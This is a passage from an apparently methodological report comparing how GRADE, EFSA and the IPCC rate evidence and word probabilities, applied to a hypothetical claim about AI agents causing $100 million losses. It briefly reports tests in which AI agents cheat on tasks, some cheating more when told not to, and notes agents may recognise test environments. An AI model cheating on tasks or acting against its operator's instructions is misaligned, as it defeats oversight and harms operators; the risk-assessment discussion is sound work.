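The team also checked how well the ratings distinguished stable estimates from unstable ones. They used the C index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stable estimate has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unstable one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.50, and the ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

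Gartlehner and colleagues conclude that many low ratings are too strict. Their sample may exaggerate this, because it included only questions that eventually received a high rating. That excluded questions on which early results were weak and later ones contradictory. Each final estimate also included the early studies it was compared with, which makes the early estimates look more stable.

Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) later avoided the first problem in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* by following 207 Cochrane reviews, covering all ratings, through to their next update. The odds that a rating would change were 2.1 times as high if it started at low or very low as if it started at moderate or high. But when ratings did change, the effect size shifted no more in one direction than in the other.

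*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) examined the results themselves in 150 reviews. The table shows how often updating a review left both the effect's direction and its statistical significance unchanged.

| Original rating | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
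| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High ratings held up well, but very low ones held up as often as moderate ones. Reading "very low certainty" as "probably wrong" is therefore a mistake, at least for medical treatments.

Stability is also an imperfect measure of whether a rating is correct. If every study has the same flaw, new studies will confirm the old answer, as happened with the observational studies of hormone therapy. Tests of AI agents could likewise agree for years if they all ran in environments that the agents recognised as simulations.

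### Scoring a probability against events

Nobody can show that a "low certainty" rating was wrong without first deciding what it predicts, because the rating allows for the estimate either changing or staying the same. Gartlehner's team could run their test only because the survey had attached percentages to the labels, and GRADE's own definition contains none. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues try to supply some from the same 150 reviews in *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence*. With a 10% margin of error, they found that the chance of an estimate staying the same fell by about 20% with each step down in certainty. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the lower three levels barely differ, so the percentages depend heavily on what counts as a change.

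A probability can be scored against the outcome without such translation. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An expert who gave 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. AISI's chief executive expected the Zero Energy test to last "a lot longer", which can't be scored this way because it gives no probability or date. A forecast with a 70% probability that no model would complete the test within a year could have been scored.

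EFSA's ranges are harder to score than single numbers. An expert who always answers 0–100% can never be wrong, so a fair test has to reward narrow ranges as well as accurate ones.

Rare events are a bigger obstacle. Suppose experts give each of 50 unrelated hazards a 2% chance of happening, and the true chance is 4%. We should expect two events instead of one, but there is still a 13% chance of seeing none. We would need roughly 400 such forecasts to have a good chance of noticing that the experts were wrong by a factor of two. AI hazards are also related to each other, since one advance in AI could make many of them more likely at once.

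The example claim will have only one outcome, in 2030. Suppose one expert gives it 3% and another 21%, the two ends of the invented range from the earlier section on probability bounds. If no such loss occurs, the evidence favours the first expert by a factor of only 1.2 (97% ÷ 79%), whereas a loss would favour the second by a factor of seven. Three years without a loss would therefore be very weak evidence of who had judged better.

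Experts in food safety and toxicology face the same difficulty. They can differ widely. Toxicologists on the naphthalenes panel, for example, chose extra factors from 2.5 to 10, but such a spread does not show who is right. The reliability and stability studies above tested GRADE and its variants, so they cannot show whether statements that EFSA's panels call "likely" come true 66–90% of the time.

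When there are few outcomes to check estimates against, experts can be tested on questions that already have answers. In Roger Cooke's method, experts give ranges for quantities that the organiser knows and they don't, such as the result of an unpublished study. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges were both accurate and narrow. This is useful only if the test questions resemble the real one. For AI agents, experts could predict the results of safety tests before publication. Poor predictions would be a good reason to doubt an expert's judgements about $100 million losses, though an expert who predicts well may still judge those losses poorly.

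EFSA could also check a panel's reliability before any outcome is known by giving the same evidence to a second, separate panel. If one panel answered 10–33% and the other 66–90%, officials would learn that the choice of experts mattered more than either range suggested. Using two panels would roughly double the cost, so it makes sense only for the few judgements that expensive decisions depend on.

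## Wording the result so that readers understand it

A rating or a probability is only useful if readers understand it as the assessors intended. Both GRADE and EFSA have rules for wording results, and researchers have tested some of these wordings on readers.

### GRADE's standard phrases

GRADE's users can report an effect and its certainty separately or combine them in one sentence. For the combined version, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, provide standard phrases. These are the main ones for a treatment that reduces something:

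| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Results in a large reduction | Reduces slightly | Results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | Probably (or likely) results in a large reduction | Probably reduces slightly | Probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | May result in a large reduction | May reduce slightly | May result in little to no difference |
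| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The same | The same |

Writers judge the size of an effect from the best estimate, because the certainty rating already accounts for the width of the interval. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from 1.2 points worse to 4.2 points better, and a change of 1 point is enough to matter. If certainty is low, writers should say that the treatment "may increase quality of life". It would be wrong to say that it has no effect just because the interval includes zero.

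The team developed the phrases in workshops and tested them in a survey of 110 people, of whom 72% were methodologists and 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. Respondents rated each phrase as unacceptable, acceptable or ideal, so the survey shows what specialists accept rather than what readers understand. Some respondents warned that readers could take "may" as "may or may not". The team had planned to revise any phrase that more than 40% rejected. For low-certainty evidence, 57% rejected "suggests", but the team kept it as an alternative to "may".

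"Likely" is a poor choice in reports on AI hazards because EFSA and the IPCC give it different ranges of probability, while in GRADE it means moderate certainty and has no percentage. GRADE's alternative, "probably", avoids this confusion. No later event can prove a statement with "may" wrong, which is also the problem with "could" in a vague claim. Assessors who use "may" should state the threshold and period in the same sentence.

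### EFSA's rules

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes eight kinds of statement about uncertainty. The examples are shortened from EFSA's online tutorial for communicators.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with no uncertainty stated | Feed containing the mould toxin zearalenone is a low health risk for sheep |
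| Source of uncertainty | Data on the toxin's effects were limited |
| Size or direction of uncertainty, in words or symbols | Uncertainty about the animals' exposure was very high |
| Inconclusive | The experts could not reach a conclusion for cats |
| Single probability | 50% certain that EU greenhouses contain 10,000–200,000 infested tulips |
| Range of probability | 66–90% certain (likely) that an ageing population contributed to the rise in listeria cases |
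| Probability distribution | 16 in 100 slaughtered dairy cows were pregnant; 50% certain that the average was 9–27, and 98% certain that it was 2–60 |
| Distribution showing both variation and uncertainty | Toddlers take in too much of a fungicide from apples on 10 days in 10,000; 95% certain that the number is 1–40 |

Some conclusions have no stated uncertainty because the law requires a plain answer or because a standard procedure already allows for the usual uncertainties. EFSA's tutorial asks assessors to state the level of certainty behind such conclusions elsewhere, for example in a list of frequently asked questions. EFSA discourages phrases like "very high uncertainty" unless a number defines them.

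If the assessors give a number, communicators may add a word after it but may not replace it with one. They must also say which event, population, place and period the number refers to. Hart and colleagues prefer "90% certain" to "90% probability" because readers may mistake a probability for a frequency. For the same reason, communicators should write frequencies in a form such as "3 in 10,000 sheep" and keep percentages for the experts' certainty.

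For readers with the least background, EFSA wants the more probable outcome stated. An event with a 5% probability is described as "95% certain" not to happen, because "5% certain" could mislead. This is sensible for most questions about food, but it could obscure a small chance of disaster. If experts gave a 5% probability that an AI-assisted attack would shut down a country's hospitals next year, readers would be told that the experts were 95% certain it would not. In EFSA's focus groups, stressing the high probability of a low risk seemed to leave people's view of the risk unchanged, while stressing the low probability of a higher risk led some to revise their view upwards and others downwards. This is weak evidence, because the groups compared these framings for only one statement. Stating both probabilities would be safer for a possible disaster, although no group had a majority that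 preferred statements combining the two.

### Low certainty read as "does not work"

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, ran two trials with 2,140 American adults. Participants saw a graphic in which eye protection reduced the chance of covid-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions labelled the evidence as high quality and others as low, and the second trial added a version with no label. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, such as how effective they thought eye protection was. These are the average answers in the second trial:

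| Question | Low quality | No label | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information trustworthy? | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Is eye protection effective? | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Would you wear it in busy places? | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

The "low" label slightly reduced trust (by 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary) and perceived effectiveness (by 0.19) compared with no label. The differences in willingness to wear eye protection could have been due to chance, although in the first trial willingness was 0.18 standard deviations lower with the "low" label than with the "high" one.

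Readers therefore took weak evidence partly as a sign of a weaker effect. Someone who doubts a surprisingly large effect may reasonably expect the true one to be smaller, but a low GRADE rating also allows for a larger effect. Still, the average reader was far from concluding that eye protection does not work.

A later series of three experiments is closer to AI hazards because it concerned a danger rather than a remedy. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested 6,489 people in Britain. In the first experiment, everyone read that covid-19 would kill an estimated 8 in 100 people who tested positive. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, because experts disagreed or data were lacking. Those people trusted the figure less and were less willing to use it in their own decisions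 or have the government use it. The added statement accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers.

Across the three studies, calling the quality of the evidence uncertain had much the same effect as calling it low. Giving a reason for the label did not change its effect. The main questions were about trust and decisions, so the answers don't show whether readers thought the disease was less deadly. But if officials set aside an estimate of an AI hazard because of its label, they may act as if the hazard were small.

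One drawback of publishing every reason for rating down the certainty of evidence is that readers may think a treatment less effective. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public*, planned a trial of how readers respond to several sources of uncertainty. In the finished trial, readers who saw three sources tended to think a drug less effective than readers who saw two did.

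### Silence read as certainty

In the second American trial, people who saw no label answered more like those told the evidence was high quality than like those told it was low quality. Schneider and colleagues suggest that readers may assume evidence is good unless told otherwise. Or readers may assume it is average and react more strongly to a "low quality" label than to a "high quality" one.

Another pair of trials suggests that readers are sometimes less trusting. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) gave people in the United States and Norway a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses protects against covid-19. When the summary had no explicit statement about uncertainty, 67% of the Americans and 81% of the Norwegians still agreed that not enough was known to be sure. A plain statement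 of the uncertainty raised agreement among the Americans to 89%.

Even if a label stating uncertainty reduces trust, leaving it out could backfire when the findings change. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. Stating the uncertainty from the start protected trust in the health authority when the finding later changed. Findings about AI agents can change within months, so people assessing these agents have a particularly strong reason to be open about uncertainty.

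### "May" and "unlikely" read as probabilities

Holst and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of GRADE's wording with the public. They analysed answers from 995 adults, who saw the overall uncertainty described in GRADE's language, in plainer language such as "not very confident", or not at all. Half the versions also gave a margin of error for the effect. Participants chose one of four answers to say how sure they were about the effect of glasses, and the researchers counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as correct.

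| Wording | US | US, with margin of error | Norway | Norway, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 21% | 22% | 43% | 46% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |

The Americans who read GRADE's language with a margin of error did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Plain language helped when there was no margin of error, while the benefit of GRADE's language was unclear. The test was rather strict, however. Someone who answered "very unsure" about low-certainty evidence was marked wrong, although that is not an unreasonable answer.

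More Norwegians than Americans answered "very unsure" (25% against 16%). Holst and colleagues suspect this was partly due to the translation, which changed "may reduce" to "can possibly reduce". Neither they nor Santesso and colleagues asked readers what percentage they associated with "may", so these studies don't show how many people read it as a probability.

There is also little evidence on how doctors read these phrases. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review of research on groups that write clinical guidelines, found that newer versions of GRADE's summary tables improved understanding. But the trials compared whole tables, so they can't show how doctors read a single word like "may", and half of them were poorly reported.

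Hart and colleagues describe research in which people most often used "unlikely" for outcomes that never happen. In another experiment, readers saw a 20% chance described in four ways. When the description was "unlikely" alone or began with that word, they tended to think of outcomes at the extreme end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first and the word second, their answers were spread evenly around the correct one. EFSA's rule on word order is based on this finding.

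Readers tend to place the IPCC's probability terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Giving readers the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly, but printing the numbers beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ranges.

The severity of an event can also affect how people interpret probability words, but the direction varies between studies. In some, people took words like "unlikely" to mean a lower probability when the event was severe, and in others a higher one. Anyone describing a possible AI disaster should therefore give the numerical probability.

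### A range read as variation

A range can show how much something varies or how uncertain experts are about one value. In a weather experiment that Hart and colleagues cite, many people who saw a graphic of a temperature range focused on one end. The researchers thought these people had mistaken uncertainty about one temperature for the normal change between day and night. Writing the range and its probability together in words greatly reduced the error.

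AI results can easily cause the same confusion. In Gray Swan's tests, models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. This range shows a real difference between models, but a reader could think it means nobody knows how often a typical model cheats. Conversely, if experts estimated one model's cheating rate at 1–10%, a reader might think its behaviour varied that much from day to day.

In two studies, about a fifth of participants who were shown a range relied on the highest value or one of the extremes. A central estimate reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it. Readers who see only one limit tend to think of values close to it, so "more than 30%" suggests a value not far above 30%. "More than" also draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, and "less than" to the possibility that it won't. Probability bounds analysis often gives results with one limit, so assessors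 should print both ends, such as 0–15% instead of "less than 15%". This seems sensible, but Hart and colleagues found no study comparing the two versions.

In Holst and colleagues' trials, including a margin of error in the summary helped some readers understand that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the risk. With the margin, 27% understood this, compared with 2% without it. But among readers of the plain-language version, the margin also made the evidence as a whole seem less certain than the researchers intended.

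### What EFSA's audiences preferred

EFSA held focus groups in 2016 with 39 people, including officials, campaigners, industry representatives and members of the public. Its 2017 online survey, run in six languages, received over 1,900 responses, and 96% of respondents said that information about uncertainty was at least helpful.

In the focus groups, five of the seven members of the public preferred a statement with "about an 80% chance", and none preferred a range such as 66–90%. Only one of eight in the industry group chose the range. Yet EFSA recommends ranges and advises against "about", because people differ in how much leeway they think the word allows. EFSA may be right, since the wording people like best isn't always the one they understand best. But its studies mostly measured preferences and how clear people found each statement, so they can't show which wording people understand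 best.

The focus groups revealed two misunderstandings. Members of the public thought the plus and minus signs in a table of uncertainties cancelled each other out. Some campaigners thought the uncertainties contradicted EFSA's conclusion that there was no health concern. Communicators now have to say that the experts had already taken the uncertainties into account.

The findings on quality labels and GRADE's phrases come only from health examples, and EFSA's audience studies covered only food. The research on probability words and ranges also covers weather and climate, so it is more likely to apply to AI. None of these studies tested a claim about AI hazards.

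### One sentence in both systems

Consider this sentence from an imaginary report:

> There is limited evidence that strict instructions stop AI agents from cheating.

"Limited evidence" might mean that there are few studies, that the studies are poor or that the instructions have little effect. "Stop" suggests that cheating would end completely. Readers also can't tell which agents the sentence covers or what the strict instructions replace.

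In Kouremetis's tests of 22 models, cheating fell from 33.0% with basic instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones. Suppose a GRADE panel starts this evidence at high certainty. It rates down one level because the tests used current models on cybersecurity tasks, and another because four models cheated more when told not to. The standard phrase for a large effect would give:

> Strict instructions may result in a large reduction in cheating by AI agents working in companies in 2027, compared with basic instructions (low certainty).

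Some readers will take "may" to mean "may or may not", which tells them nothing. Others will conclude from "low certainty" that strict instructions probably don't work, and may not bother to write any. The panel could add the two percentages from the tests and explain that the true reduction might be smaller or larger. This would at least show why the reduction is called "large", but the trials with margins of error suggest that many readers would still misjudge the certainty.

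EFSA's experts would give a probability. With an invented range, their sentence might be:

> The experts are 66–90% certain (likely) that in 2027, strict instructions will at least halve the share of tasks in which AI agents working in companies cheat, compared with basic instructions.

A hurried reader could mistake 66–90% for the share of agents that will obey, the size of the reduction, or the share of experts who agree. Writing "in the experts' joint judgement" would make the last mistake less likely. The sentence also doesn't describe the evidence, so readers may assume the evidence is good. The experts should add that they relied on laboratory tests of earlier models.

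## Choosing between an evidence rating and a probability range

Even if assessors had all read the same studies, they would give a minister a different answer about the example claim under each of the three conventions. In the versions below, the evidence is mainly tests of earlier models, and its GRADE rating is very low. The experts' judgments of the claim's three parts give a range of 3–21%, which is an invented figure.

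### The example claim written three ways

An IPCC author team would probably describe the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, so it could give neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence:

> There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions will cause at least US$100 million of damage in a single incident between 2027 and 2029.

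A minister who is told only that experts disagree could ask them to explain why, but can't tell from that statement whether they are arguing over 1% versus 5% or over 5% versus 80%.

A GRADE panel would use its standard phrase for the lowest rating:

> The evidence is very uncertain about whether an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions will cause at least US$100 million of damage in a single incident between 2027 and 2029 (very low certainty).

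The minister now knows not to rely on the existing studies. The evidence table would also show that researchers measured cheating and break-ins instead of financial losses, which is a good reason to fund a register of incidents. The table would not help the minister decide how much to spend on preventing incidents.

EFSA's experts would give numbers and state what they had left out:

> The experts are 79–97% certain that no AI agent acting against its operator's instructions will cause US$100 million or more of damage in a single incident between 2027 and 2029. This leaves a 3–21% chance that one will. The range applies only if the laws on AI agents do not change.

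A probability range lets the minister compare the hazard with others. Suppose the government already pays for defences against a flood that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage over the same three years. The experts think the AI incident is at least three times as probable, so it would be odd to spend nothing on it. However, the minister may not realise how little evidence the range is based on.

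### How the designs compare

| Criterion | IPCC style | GRADE style | EFSA style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says how likely the harm is | Not when evidence is limited and agreement low | No | Yes, unless the result is inconclusive |
| Separates hazards that all have weak evidence | Slightly, by level of agreement | Only in the evidence table | Yes, if the ranges differ enough |
| Shows what research would help | Only in the explanation | Yes, by listing weaknesses | Yes, if experts judge the parts separately |
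| Can be scored later | Only the likelihood terms | Not without added percentages | Yes |
| Avoids false precision | Mostly | Yes | Only if experts make their ranges wide enough |

GRADE does badly on the second criterion because of the floor effect, which leaves most AI hazards with the same label. Probability ranges have a similar problem if experts give 1–66% for every hazard, because the minister still can't tell the hazards apart. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the top two risks had almost the same average, so nobody could rank one above the other on probability alone.

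GRADE and EFSA are equally useful for planning research, but in different ways. GRADE's table shows what is wrong with the existing studies, such as the lack of data on losses. The three-part calculation shows which unknown widens the range most. In the invented example, that is how often safeguards fail. A study could correct a serious weakness in the evidence and still hardly change the probability.

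### The case for rating the evidence first

Exact probabilities are hard to justify, especially near 0% or 100%. In EFSA's *Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions*, which used an invented data set, an assessor had to estimate the average share of cauliflower that people eat raw. The assessor was 97.5% sure that it was no more than 30%, and 99% sure that it was no more than 40%, but declined to give a limit for 99.9%. Exact probabilities will be even harder to justify for AI agents that nobody has built yet.

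People who rate evidence can at least point to a study for each judgement, though tests of GRADE show that raters often disagree. Experts who give a probability range can rarely explain why its upper limit should be, say, 21% rather than 30%.

There is also an ethical argument for rating the evidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) compares public policy with a criminal trial. Jurors should not convict someone merely because guilt seems likely; they need concrete evidence, and many people want the same before a government harms anyone. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts concluded, largely from circumstantial evidence and Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, that he was probably pursuing nuclear weapons. Michael Morell, a former senior CIA official, later wrote that the analysts' failure to ask themselves how confident they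 were was a bigger mistake than reaching the wrong conclusion.

### The case for giving a range

A low rating tells the minister nothing about how likely the harm is, and neither does a label like Uuk and colleagues' "weakly plausible".

Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a case in which the evidence was weak and the probability very high. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was almost certain that it was part of a weapons programme. But he had found no other parts of the programme, so he could report that judgement only with "low confidence". Bush decided against a strike because his policy required an imminent threat, and the low confidence made that hard to show.

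Demanding good evidence before bombing another country seems right. If Bush had only been deciding whether to watch the site more closely, near-certainty would have been enough, even if the evidence behind it was weak. The same applies to measures against AI hazards that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, so the minister needs the probability as well as the evidence rating.

The difficulty of giving exact numbers is also a weaker objection to ranges than to single probabilities. EFSA's rules allowed the assessor in the cauliflower trial to give two limits and decline to give a third. Experts who know very little can give a wide range such as 1–66%.

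But a calculation can make a rough range look exact, even if the experts are not overconfident. The 3% and 21% in the example depend partly on where EFSA's scale divides "unlikely" from "about as likely as not". If the scale had used 10–30% and 30–70% instead of 10–33% and 33–66%, the same calculation would have given 3–20%. The difference is too small to matter, but it shows that the result isn't precise to the last digit.

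Some people worry that precise probabilities will bias the officials who read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers have rarely tested such claims rigorously, so the worry is a weak reason to withhold numbers.

### Whether a probability needs a confidence rating beside it

Experts take the quality of the evidence into account when they give a probability. If they trust the evidence less, they choose one further from 0% or 100%, or give a wider range. Benford and colleagues therefore see no need to require good evidence before experts do this. They say the IPCC lets authors quantify uncertainty when evidence is robust or agreement is high, but they agree with critics who think a probability can express any state of the evidence, as long as the question is well-defined.

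Standard decision theory partly supports them. Suppose two hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss, one according to decades of records and the other according to a few experts' guesses. The expected loss is $10 million in both cases. If the minister has to make a final decision today, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 million in either case.

If the minister can wait, further study has value for only one of the two hazards, although both start with a probability of 10%. Suppose the safeguard costs $8 million, which is too much for a 10% risk. A study of the less-documented hazard would show that the true figure is either 1% or 19%, with equal chances. At 19%, the safeguard would save an average of $9.5 million, or $1.5 million more than it costs. There is a 50% chance of this result, so the study is worth $750,000 to the minister. A study of the well-documented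 hazard would be worth nothing because it would leave the estimate at 10%.

So the minister needs to know more than the probability, but a single confidence rating is a poor way to provide the rest. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiments, each part separately influenced how national security professionals judged a decision, and even inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart. Readers of a "low confidence" rating have to guess which part the assessors mean. GRADE's evidence table covers the first part, and a probability range mainly covers the second. Neither format has to include the third, although the value of a new study depends on it.

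Readers can also misunderstand how a confidence rating relates to the probability. *Financial climate risk* (2024) cites Risbey and Kandlikar's 2007 analysis of IPCC reports, which found that pairing low confidence with a very high or very low likelihood could cause confusion. If a team called a disaster "very unlikely (0–10%)" with low confidence, a reader might plan for 5% or might ignore the number. Risbey and Kandlikar would make a statement only as precise as the team's understanding allows, so a team that doubts "0–10%" should give a wider range.

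*Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends using both an evidence rating and a probability range. From the same evidence, assessors can often make a precise statement with low confidence or a vaguer one with high confidence, and the paper argues that the IPCC should do this systematically. It attributes the opposition to "overzealous Bayesianism", meaning too strict a belief that probabilities alone should express uncertainty.

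Rating confidence in each limit of a range has a clear advantage for quantities. In a finding reproduced in *ClimateX* (2023), the IPCC puts equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. Someone planning sea defences would want to know that the upper limit is less certain.

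High confidence in "3–21%" is harder to interpret. Climate sensitivity has a true value that either lies between 2°C and 5°C or does not, but no later measurement will show that the probability of the AI incident was really 12%, because the incident will only happen or not happen. The most useful interpretation is that new evidence is unlikely to move the experts' estimate outside the range. Assessors could say that directly and add which findings would move it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that decision-makers need to know "how firm the ground is" under their science. A sentence or two about the evidence conveys this better than a second scale.

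### Rare catastrophes and the 0–1% range

The lowest range on EFSA's scale, "almost impossible (0–1%)", is too wide for disasters that would do enormous damage. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $9 billion at a probability of 0.9% and $10 million at 0.001%. Both probabilities get the same label, although the first loss is 900 times the second. The IPCC's lowest range, "exceptionally unlikely", is also 0–1%.

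Some EFSA assessors have used a scale with finer steps at the bottom, but this doesn't solve the problem. The *Assessment of low pathogenic avian influenza virus transmission via raw poultry meat* has separate terms for 2–10% and 1–2%, then a single term for everything up to 1%, apart from "negligible" for probabilities indistinguishable from zero. Under its rules, two "very unlikely" steps (1–2% each) combine to "very unlikely". If the steps are independent, the probability of both is at most 0.04%, so the label overstates it by a factor of at least 25. The error is cautious, but it could lead a government to spend heavily on the wrong danger.

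Since EFSA lets experts choose their own ranges, assessors of AI catastrophes could divide the bottom of the scale into steps of ten:

| Probability | Odds | Expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| 0.01–0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 0.001–0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10 million to $100 million |

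The cauliflower trial suggests that few people can tell one chance in 5,000 from one in 50,000 by intuition. Experts can make the task easier by splitting the catastrophe into steps and judging the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Four steps at 10% each give 0.01%, and 10% is easier to judge, but errors in the steps also multiply.

Experts should also allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Suppose they calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they have overlooked something important. If the disaster's probability would be 10% in that case, the possible oversight alone adds 0.01 percentage points, which is 100 times the original estimate. A figure as low as one in a million would therefore be hard to defend for most AI catastrophes. Experts who cannot narrow the range below 1% should publish 0–1% and tell officials that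 the expected loss could be anything up to 1% of the damage the disaster would cause.

### Advice and rules for AI assessments

Some AI researchers have reached conclusions similar to EFSA's. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws on risk science, the study of how to assess and manage risks. It proposes that assessors replace a statement that a model has a 40% chance of giving inaccurate information with a range such as 25–50%, then rate the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. To help readers picture the range, the paper compares 25% with getting two heads in a row when tossing a coin, and 50% with getting heads on a single toss.

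One study found that 21 of 28 sets of results from tests of AI hiring tools gave only single figures, with no indication of how much these might vary.

Wilson and colleagues' own example shows how hard it is to choose a good range. They reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. Under a common rule of thumb, a ranking is discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that standard, 55% of the rankings were discriminatory, but only 21% were with a threshold of about 67%. They combined the two results, including the margins of error, into a 19.67–56.70% chance of harm.

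EFSA's assessors would object that the two ends of the range use different thresholds for harm. Choosing one threshold narrows the range to less than three percentage points. It would be clearer to publish both results separately, and with fewer decimal places because the researchers themselves call the underlying knowledge weak.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lets developers choose how to express their risk estimates. It applies to the most advanced models and requires developers who sign the code to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give a number, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or words, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with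 the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

A GRADE rating alone would not meet this requirement, because it does not estimate probability. But a developer could meet it by writing "unlikely" without a percentage. A regulator might then read "unlikely" as 10–33%, as in an EFSA opinion, or as 0–33%, as in an IPCC report.

Other parts of the chapter are easier to comply with using numbers. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for several uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Nobody can work out that accuracy if those assessments used only words like "moderate". Developers must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, which may be a range of dates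 or a probability distribution.

Full reports go to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. Outsiders could check developers' forecasts only if those summaries included each probability and the exact claim it refers to.

### A combined format

Assessors can put a probability range, an evidence table and a list of unquantified uncertainties in one short report. For the example claim, with the same invented range, it might look like this:

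| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions will cause at least US$100 million of damage in a single incident |
| Probability | 3–21% that it happens; 79–97% that it does not |
| How the experts reached it | Access 90–95%; a harmful action, given access, 33–66%; failure to stop it, given such an action, 10–33% |
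| Main evidence | Tests of models up to late 2026; records of real coding sessions |
| Weaknesses in the evidence | Researchers measured misconduct instead of losses; later models may behave differently; most tests were simulations |
| GRADE certainty | Very low |
| Not included in the probability | New laws on AI agents. The experts could not judge whether governments will pass any, and assumed they will not |
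| What would change the estimate most | Tests of how often safeguards stop a harmful action |
| When to check it | Early 2030 |

This combination of a probability range and an evidence table would meet all five criteria better than any of the three sentences at the start of the section. The minister can use the range to compare this hazard with others, and the table shows how little evidence supports the range. After 2029, others can check the probability against what happened.

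Readers who see a low probability next to "very low certainty" may discount the danger twice, although the experts have already widened their range to allow for the weak evidence. Assessors should explain this allowance directly below the range. In a one-sentence summary, they could replace the GRADE label with the main weakness in the evidence, such as "no study has measured losses on this scale".

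Wilson and colleagues propose a similar one-page summary, the AI Risk Report Card, which ends with an overall level of risk. In their hiring example, moderate harm and high uncertainty produce a rating of "very high risk". A minister couldn't tell from that label whether to prevent the harm or pay for more research, so the combined format is better without an overall risk level. The researchers say nobody has tested their card on readers, and nobody has tested the combined format either.

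The main drawback of probability ranges is how much of the experts' time they take. In the fertiliser assessment, Koutsoumanis and colleagues gave the experts nearly five weeks to make their individual judgements on 52 combinations. For a later EFSA opinion on pig protein, *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7*, experts had one week for nine processes. Both schedules allow about ten judgements a week. Training, evidence review and group discussion take additional time. A dozen AI hazards with three parts each would need 36 judgements, or about a month at that rate, and developers might release new models in the meantime. When EFSA's bird flu assessors had only a month for their draft report, they decided they had no time for a structured elicitation.

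Choosing from a few fixed ranges takes less work. The experts on chicken welfare had three, all above 50%. For AI hazards, experts could use the same ranges to say how sure they are that a harm will *not* happen. But "more than 90% certain that it will not happen" would cover both a 9% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, so this method is suitable only when the possible losses are moderate.

Assessors could start by giving every hazard a rough, wide probability range in a single meeting. They would then need the full format only for hazards whose range includes the probability at which the minister's decision would change.
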